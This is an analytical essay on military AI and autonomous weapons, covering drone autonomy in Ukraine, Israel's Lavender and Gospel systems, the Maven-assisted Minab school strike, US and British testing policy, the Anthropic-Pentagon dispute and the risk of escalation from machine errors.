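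Russia and Ukraine have both put growing effort into drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the share of attacks that succeed at about 10 to 20 per cent under constant manual control and about 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation, which in her usage includes terminal guidance. She also writes that drones with this software often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree, since success rates of 15 and 75 per cent imply averages of about 6.7 and 1.3 attempts per success.

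These figures look like estimates rather than measurements. Bondar puts the gain at three to four times, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80, but a rise from 10 to 70 would be sevenfold. Her study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who have products to sell. Ukrainian forces also expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The figures also don't show how often a pilot marked the wrong object.

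Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reports Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and calculates that this would increase killing power twelve-fold. That seems too high, because if the number of drones stays the same and half of them become three and a half times as likely to hit, total hits rise only 2.25-fold. A twelve-fold rise would also require a far larger fleet.

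Skilled pilots may still do better than the software. Transformer lists short battery life and lower accuracy than skilled humans among the limits of weapons such as the AI-guided Bumblebee drone. This is compatible with Bondar's figures, because a skilled pilot is harder to beat than an average one under jamming. She reports that soldiers can learn to fly drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so part of the benefit is that an army short of good pilots needs fewer of them.

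Software that finds targets on its own was less mature when Bondar wrote her study. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sells a module the size of a bar of soap that detects objects from a kilometre away and sorts them into types, including infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks. The study gives the module's range and precision, but not how often it confuses a civilian car with a military one. Bondar writes that such software can counter decoys and camouflage, but also lists them among its most pressing problems.

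The study offers some support for Pete Hegseth's argument that armies should learn from use. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. Its engineers then update every station remotely. But learning from use is easier for defenders who can keep listening to a new drone than for attackers whose recordings are destroyed when their drones explode.

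Bondar says autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield mainly because AI was not good enough. Ukraine kept people in charge of choosing targets even while fighting for survival, which fits the view that unreliability restrains armed forces. But its army was also planning to buy terminal guidance in very large numbers. Unreliability limited the use of AI to choose targets much more than its use to guide weapons to targets that people had already chosen.

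### Two reports of attacks without an operator

At a press conference in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that ten Ukrainian drones had used onboard AI to find and attack Russian soldiers after their communications link was cut. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024, near the contested town of Chasiv Yar, and treats it as unconfirmed. According to Tom's Hardware, the drones reportedly hit a couple of soldiers and one truck. It also notes that Ukraine bans drones from making the final choice to attack a person without human involvement. Officials at the press conference said that the government was discussing the ban with defence companies.

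If the account is accurate, Bondar's 2025 statement that autonomy had not reached the battlefield was true of regular operations but not of a secret trial. Kokhanovskyy is in the drone business, so he may benefit from the publicity. Even if the account is true, the test reveals little about target identification. Near a contested front line, most people and vehicles a drone encounters belong to one army or the other, so even weak software can be correct in a high share of its alarms. The reported result doesn't show what the other drones did, or whether any turned towards Ukrainian troops.

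The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. They said the group of about six drones carried cameras but no antennas and sent out no radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia minicomputers loaded with pictures of the terrain, for navigation, and with code that showed which objects they could recognise. The investigators concluded that an operator had sent a drone towards the petrol station, where it was to pick out propane tanks by itself.

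A missing antenna does not prove this, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates or is piloted through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need one either. The camera and the recognition code are stronger evidence, but they come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza points out that the article did not picture the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia did confirm from photographs that the parts were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

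Bondar told reporters that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone fully autonomous. Under the American directive, whether it was fully autonomous would depend on how specifically the operator had selected the targets. If the tanks at one named petrol station count as a specific group of targets, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous.

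The deaths appear to have resulted from a navigation failure, not a recognition error, after people chose to attack a petrol station in a city. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks. Counting this as mistaken identification would blame the wrong part of the system and overlook the decision to send the drone there.

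Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea. By these accounts, both armies were testing autonomous attacks by the summer of 2026, but Meduza reports that they used machine vision on a large scale only to finish attacks on targets that people had chosen.

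### Gaza: the Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI at an earlier step in the targeting process, to decide which buildings and people its analysts should look at. The Gospel, Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military says the system draws on current intelligence, and that an analyst compares its recommendation with his or her own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021.

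Lavender recommends people as potential targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender learned patterns from data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those patterns among most of Gaza's population. Lavender gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often might raise the score. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. The list of potential targets reached as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

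The reported error rate of 10 per cent comes from the same officers. They said intelligence staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. Because the sample included only people the system had marked, the 90 per cent figure is a positive predictive value. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked in error, but not all of them would have been killed, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true number marked in error could be between about 2,400 and 5,000.

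The figure is also less certain because the staff compared Lavender's labels with other intelligence, which may have been wrong. The officers said, too, that the threshold changed during the war as commanders asked for more targets. Lowering it adds people with weaker links to the armed groups, so a check made at one threshold would probably understate the errors at a lower one. The officers said the system could mislabel police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, among others, because of their communication patterns.

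Human review could have removed many of these errors, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to check that an attack would be lawful.

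The two accounts differ more on how officers used the software than on the software itself. A database that ranks people can work as a target list if nobody looks beyond the ranking, whatever the rules require. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without records of how long reviewers took and how many recommendations they rejected. The Israeli personnel in the "Black Box Warfare" experiment tended to distrust the algorithm, which suggests that Israeli officers do not habitually accept such advice. But an experiment cannot reproduce wartime pressure from commanders for more targets, which was a large part of what the six officers described.

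### Iran: Maven and the school in Minab

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire. That is about one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared targets before the war began, so the rate doesn't measure how long they had to check each one. They prepared targets largely with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff turn them into proposed targets. Officials say that work on target lists that once took staff hours took several minutes.

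On 28 February 2026 two Tomahawk missiles hit one of the targets, an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

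Early accounts blamed the destruction of an Iranian school mainly on human error and outdated data. The most detailed later account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They also said the failure began with outdated data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017 and that it had a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

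The wrong record then went into Maven, which listed the site among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or contradictory intelligence, but could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for contradictions, and a person familiar with the work said it had already caught some.

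This differs from the automation bias in the aircraft experiments, where people accepted a machine's wrong answer. Here, people seem to have relied on a check that the machine wasn't making. The school was misidentified as a barracks, but image recognition didn't cause the error. Better image recognition would have helped only if someone had set it to compare recent pictures of the site with the old record.

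Hegseth had also weakened a check on targeting when he cut the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The officials said nobody from these teams reviewed the school site, though a review was not mandatory and they do not know whether it would have caught the mistake. They also blamed the order for an overwhelming attack at the start of the war, which left less time to finalise targets. The hurry came from the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and Maven made it possible to plan at that speed.

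Several other news reports, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, summarise the same Bloomberg investigation, so they do not confirm its findings independently. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

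By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation of the Minab school strike. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people decide what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that no available reporting shows AI choosing the school independently. They may all be right, but an officer can approve a target without knowing what it is if the file describes a school as a naval base.

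### What combat records leave out

The Minab strike became known because it killed so many children. If another of the 1,000 targets was a disused warehouse that the database listed as a missile store, probably nobody outside the military would have noticed. The error rate therefore cannot be calculated from one reported disaster and the number of targets struck. If 99 per cent of the targets had been correct, about ten would have been wrong, but the actual rate could be much better or much worse than that.

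Uncounted misses distort hit rates in a similar way. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones and gets clear film of 60 attacks. If 45 of those succeed, it can report a success rate of 75 per cent. But if jamming and bad weather spoiled both the film and the attack for many of the other 40 drones, and only 12 of them succeeded, the real rate is 57 per cent. A manufacturer may advertise the higher figure in good faith because it may have no record of the unfilmed attacks.

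Even when an error is discovered, investigators may be unable to establish what part AI played in it. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's technology chief, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. Yet after an American strike in Iraq that year, officials said they could not determine whether anyone had used AI. Investigators would need a log for each target showing what the software recommended, which data it used, what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. Without such logs, an army trying to learn from its errors must largely guess whether to fix the model, the database or its own procedures.

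The missing records also affect what rival states learn from these wars. A foreign general can easily find the claim of 1,000 targets in a day, or of drones that succeed three or four times as often as before, but the errors needed to judge those claims are mostly secret or were never recorded. The public record of combat is therefore likely to make a rival's AI look more reliable than it is and to increase the fear of falling behind.

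## Whether governments are fielding faster and testing less

A government that fears falling behind can buy weapons sooner, test them less, or both. Governments disclose purchases in budgets and announcements, but armed forces rarely publish their test plans. The United States discloses more about its purchases and testing than China or Russia does, so most of the evidence is American.

### What the United States is buying

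In December 2025 the Pentagon launched Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. The programme is meant to get one-way attack drones, which explode when they hit the target, to combat units faster. It is weak evidence that the Pentagon is fielding AI faster, because a person can fly such a drone all the way to its target.

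The drones are cheap enough to use in large trials. As calculated earlier, an army needs about 300 checked attacks to show that a system picks a wrong target less than once in 100. Three hundred of these drones would cost about $880,000, less than a thousandth of the programme's budget. Staff, ranges, realistic targets and repeat trials would add to the cost, but an army that skips the trial saves mainly time and effort.

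On 14 October 2026, Pete Hegseth told a meeting of the Association of the US Army that he wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems. He called it a one-time investment that would take the Pentagon from buying thousands of them to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.

Press accounts disagree about which funding request contains this money. ExecutiveGov places $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance in the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request and the $50 billion outside it. But MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) both place the $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion request, which the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve some spending by a simple majority. The $53.6 billion and the $50 billion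 are therefore very probably the same money, and adding them would count it twice.

Not all of the money would buy weapons. ExecutiveGov's breakdown gives $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones, $13.5 billion for logistics and $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent of the total, is for "collaborative autonomy", the only item explicitly about autonomous behaviour.

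Congress looks unlikely to provide most of this. The House's budget resolution would let its armed services committee add at most $60 billion over ten years, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the official summary of the Senate's draft spending bill, confirms that senators moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into regular funding. The draft includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk. A temporary funding law, due to expire on 11 December, bars the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates. For now, therefore, a dispute over money is holding back American purchases, rather than doubt about whether the drones work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that if Congress refuses the money, the Pentagon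 might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones.

Total US spending is closer to Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race than when Paul Scharre applied it in 2021. Both chambers' defence bills would authorise about $1.14 trillion, which Greenberg Traurig puts at 28 per cent above the previous year. Wallace's threshold was 10 per cent after inflation. But the previous year's figure leaves out some $150 billion of one-time money, nearly all of which the Pentagon had committed by the end of September. Including it reduces the increase to about 10 per cent before inflation. If Congress also granted the full $350 billion, the increase would exceed 40 per cent. Much of the money is for munitions, ships and nuclear forces, though, and Wallace's definition requires a rival's spending to surge at the same time.

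### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and wants it running by October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own component. The preparatory work, called Project Agincourt, includes a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Army has already ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems, to field them by fiscal 2028.

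President Trump can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command, but the House bill would not. The Pentagon said in a memo published on 3 December that it planned to choose a candidate for commander by early January and work with Congress on the necessary powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* calls support for the command in the defence bill doubtful, after signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee.

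The Senate version would also give the command authority over operational testing, in which ordinary troops try weapons in realistic conditions. The command would then be responsible for fielding autonomous weapons quickly and for helping to judge whether they were ready. It might test them well because its own troops would depend on them, but it would also have deadlines to meet. The Army has promised developers more time on its test ranges, so weapons could undergo more trials before they reach soldiers.

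### China, Russia and Ukraine

Nobody can make the same comparison for China or Russia from public records. China publishes a total for defence spending but little detail about weapons programmes, and Russia classifies much of its military budget. Transformer reports that China is training autonomous drones and robots, but that does not show how fast China is fielding or how thoroughly it is testing them.

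The evidence on Russia comes mainly from the battlefield. According to *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek news report by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Russia's Lancet drones reportedly have advanced software for finding targets, but it is unclear how much people take part in the final decision. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the July attack in Zaporizhzhia, Russia was testing autonomous drones against a city where civilians still lived. This suggests that Russia tolerates errors that harm Ukrainians, though it may still test carefully for errors that would harm its own troops.

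Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to recognise and attack chosen classes of military target. According to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, it can do so without human confirmation. Kateryna Bondar, however, found in 2025 that autonomy had not reached the battlefield. Both may be right if the drone has the function but units seldom use it. Ukraine has an immediate reason to want autonomous attack whatever Russia builds, because jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots.

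### The Pentagon's review and its test office

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires senior officials to review most weapons that will choose their own targets, once before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon each time.

In the first review, reviewers examine the design and the plans for testing it. The weapon must be able to keep its attacks within a set time and area. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. In the second, they check whether realistic trials have shown that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and whether its users have suitable training and procedures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages, and engineers must test it again after changes to its software.

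The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, along with some supervised defences, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. A drone whose pilot picks the target therefore needs no senior review, even if software steers it for the last kilometre. An update that let the drone pick its own targets would generally make the review necessary. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, although the legal review is still required. Many of the drones the Pentagon is buying may never go through senior review, although ordinary weapons tests still apply to them.

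Another check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work. The armed services run most of the trials, while the office approves major test plans and reports the results to Congress. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 service members, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would also cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

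The cuts to the oversight office are the best evidence that the United States is weakening its testing. They leave fewer independent people to notice, for example, that testers tried a drone only in summer, but they do not cancel any trials. They also affect oversight of ships, aircraft and ordinary missiles, so they were not a decision about AI alone. The cuts do not show that officials skipped tests of an autonomous weapon, as they skipped tests of the V-22 Osprey. To show that, investigators would need the weapon's original test plan and a record of which trials officials dropped.

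### The Senate's draft rules

By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June 2026 to write the directive's review into law through its draft of the annual defence bill. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements not set by statute, could then no longer remove the review. The draft would also add criteria for testing and require the operational test office to ensure that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This would give the office more work, while the administration has proposed cutting its budget.

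Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. Such records might have settled whether anyone used AI in the 2024 American strike in Iraq. A new repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If units reported these incidents fully and also counted all their attacks, the Pentagon could start to calculate error rates in combat.

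The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that use in a separate bill.

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. Much of the text comes from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it. Some politicians in both parties evidently think a country can buy autonomous weapons quickly and still test them by fixed rules.

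None of this was law by early December. The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but on 14 July the full Senate did not get the votes to begin debate. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212. Staff have been negotiating a compromise, and in November Senator Tim Kaine said he expected the defence bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so his rules could return in next year's bill if they fail in this one.

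### Britain's debate over who chooses targets

Since 2022 British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began a review of its rules on autonomous systems, arguing that they were outdated. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times in May that Britain must be able to remove people from the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that officials were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets.

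Carns's argument clearly shows the reasoning behind a race to the bottom, because he justified changing British standards by what he expected rivals to do rather than by evidence that the software had become good enough. But he described removing people as an option for exceptional cases and said that strict rules would still apply. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, another defence minister, told Parliament that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force.

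The existing wording may already allow what Carns wants. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Drone Wars UK calls the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". A minister could say that human involvement was appropriate because a person chose the area and the type of target, even if software chose every vehicle that the weapon attacked.

Britain could also relax this rule without testing its weapons less. It would then have more reason to test them, because nobody would check the software's choice before each attack. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) argues for mandatory testing as Britain prepares to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. It also describes an agreement signed in August that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Such data could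 make target recognition more reliable, so in this case the pressure to keep up may improve a weapon as well as bring it into service sooner.

Britain would still need to find out how often its weapons made mistakes in use. In *Autonomous military targeting*, a critique for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without such records, ministers could not tell whether a looser rule had led to more mistaken attacks.

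### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over whether a supplier may decide that its own software is too unreliable for a weapon. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 and supplied its language model, Claude. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

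Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. He said they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. His statement was about frontier systems, the most capable general models, such as Claude, so it does not directly cover the small vision models on board drones.

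Hegseth and Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. In March 2026 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government has usually applied that label to foreign adversaries.

Hours after Hegseth first ordered the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement. Its published terms bar the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but they require human control only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already does. The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so this promise depends heavily on rules the Pentagon can change. OpenAI also said it would keep its models in data centres rather than on weapons. Transformer reports that Anthropic considered this a weak barrier because a model in a data centre can help direct an attack that a smaller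 model on a drone completes.

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the part based on one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the part based on the other. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic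 as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the administration urged the full court to refuse. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three rulings in favour of the executive in major cases since 2018.

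The two sides meant different things by reliability. Amodei worried that the model would make mistakes in a weapon, such as attacking the wrong people. The Pentagon worried that the company's restrictions would stop the model from working when commanders needed it. Removing the restrictions would prevent only the second kind of failure. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon wanted to put Claude in charge of a weapon, but it shows other suppliers that they can lose a great deal of business by refusing such a use, which weakens one source of restraint.

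### How far rivalry explains these choices

Officials often cite rivals when they ask for money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for its spending, along with munitions shortages that American operations exposed in 2026, limited factory capacity and the slow purchase of new technology. Naming a rival helps justify almost any defence budget, so these statements are weaker evidence of motive than a decision that officials would probably not have made without the rival.

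Battlefield experience explains much of the interest in drones. Hegseth argued in September that the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Cheap drones had already proved useful in that war, and an army might reach the same conclusion without knowing anything about Chinese AI, though rivalry still affects how urgently it acts. Ukraine is already at war, so its need for better weapons is hard to separate from the enemy's attacks.

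Rivalry explains the cuts to the American test office less well, because a government in a hurry could instead have paid for more ranges and testers to finish the same trials sooner. Hegseth's hostility to bureaucracy explains them at least as well, and business interests may matter too. Hegseth chose Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, as one of three leaders of a study of future warfare, although that does not show that Luckey influenced any decision about testing.

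Domestic politics also played a large part in the Anthropic dispute. Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising the government. A government concerned only with outpacing China would have had little reason to stop its contractors from using a leading American model, unless it really feared the model would fail during an operation. The appeals court's majority thought that fear was reasonable, so the government's motive remains disputed.

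Rivalry therefore explains the rush to buy autonomous weapons, and Carns's case for removing people from targeting, better than it explains weaker testing. The full race to the bottom would also require China or Russia to cut its tests in response, and the public evidence does not show whether either has.

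## Whether machine errors lead to escalation

When a weapon picks the wrong target, the harm is usually limited to the people it kills. If such a mistake could also start or widen a war, fielding weapons early would be much more dangerous. An earlier estimate, using invented figures, was that fielding an untested drone would lead to 30 deaths on average, ten of them in accidents, while waiting would lead to 100. Suppose each of those ten accidental deaths also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war that killed 100,000 people. That would add 100 deaths on average, raising the total for fielding the drone to 130 and making waiting the better choice. Pete Hegseth's case for speed therefore depends heavily on how likely such accidents are to start a war, which nobody has measured.

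### From a wrong label to a battle

Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait. A frigate's air defence fires automatically at anything its software classifies as a missile. The software mistakes the rival's low-flying patrol aircraft for one, and the frigate shoots it down, killing the crew of nine. The rival's admirals learn within minutes that the aircraft is gone, but not why. The error could lead to a battle if they conclude that the frigate's captain did it on purpose and order a strike on the ship before anyone has examined its records.

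The sequence from machine error to escalation can stop at several points. Most wrong labels lead to no shot, because a person checks them or the weapon has no permission to fire. If a shot does hit, the rival may suspect a mistake, or it may suspect an attack and still wait for more information. Suppose two rival navies' ships and aircraft meet 1,000 times a month, and the software misidentifies something once in 1,000 meetings. Suppose also that one error in ten ends in a hit, that the rival reads half of those hits as deliberate, and that in a fifth of these cases it strikes back before anyone has established the mistake. The chance of a battle is then about 1 per cent a month (1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2), or about 11 per cent a year.

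In a crisis, the navies might meet 3,000 times a month. The rival might read nine in ten mistaken hits as deliberate and strike back quickly in half of those cases. The monthly chance of such a strike would then rise to about 13 per cent, even though the software's accuracy would be unchanged.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) multiply a similar series of probabilities to study how smaller wars might draw great powers into fighting each other. No Cold War proxy conflict led to such a war, which they attribute partly to the superpowers communicating directly and having hours to make decisions, and partly to patrons being able to restrain or disown local allies. They think AI may erode these protections, but they judge only the direction of the effect, not its size.

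How a rival interprets an incident depends on what it expected beforehand. Suppose a frigate destroys a rival's aircraft in a quiet week. If the rival's admirals had put the chance of a deliberate attack that week at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the frigate's software destroying an aircraft by mistake at 1 in 100, they should think it only about 9 per cent likely that the attack was deliberate (0.001 ÷ 0.011). If they had put the chance of a software mistake at 1 in 10,000, they should think it about 91 per cent likely. In a crisis, they might put the chance of a deliberate attack at 5 per cent. They should then be 83 per cent sure that the attack was deliberate, even if they put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 100.

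A state is more likely to forgive an error by a rival's weapon if it knows the weapon is unreliable. The public record of combat probably makes weapons look more reliable than they are, since armies publicise their successes and hide or never notice their mistakes. A state that believes a rival's claims that its AI is precise will be slower to believe that the AI made an error.

In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre write that if an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, the country's leaders cannot tell whether the other side's leaders meant it as a signal. They point out that this problem also exists with human forces, whose officers sometimes exceed their orders. But a human officer can follow guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can ignore an order that no longer makes sense. An autonomous weapon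 follows its programming, so its commanders have to foresee every situation it may meet. It can therefore cause an incident without malfunctioning. The incident need not involve shooting, since a drone that strays across a border can also raise tensions.

### When automated systems react to each other

In the frigate example, people decide whether to strike back. If both sides use automated weapons, an exchange of fire could grow before anyone decides. Suppose each navy has uncrewed boats that return fire when fired on and alert the boats nearby. One boat mistakes a flare from a fishing vessel for a missile launch by a rival boat, and fires at the rival. The rival boat fires back and the boats it alerts join in. If an officer ashore needs two minutes to understand the first report, the shooting may already be over by then.

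How far such an exchange spreads depends on *r*, the average number of further attacks each attack provokes. If *r* is below 1, a single error leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) attacks, including the first, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until the boats run out of ammunition or targets, or somebody stops them. For the Phalanx gun, *r* is close to zero because the gun shoots down missiles already on their way and gives the other side nothing new to answer. For an automatic weapon that attacks the launcher, *r* is much higher.

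CNAS cites financial markets as an example of algorithms already reacting to each other in complex ways. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a leading index of American shares was briefly down about 9 per cent on the day, with much of the fall in a few minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. The halt worked because the traders all used the same exchange and its operator could stop them at once, but nobody has that power over two hostile navies.

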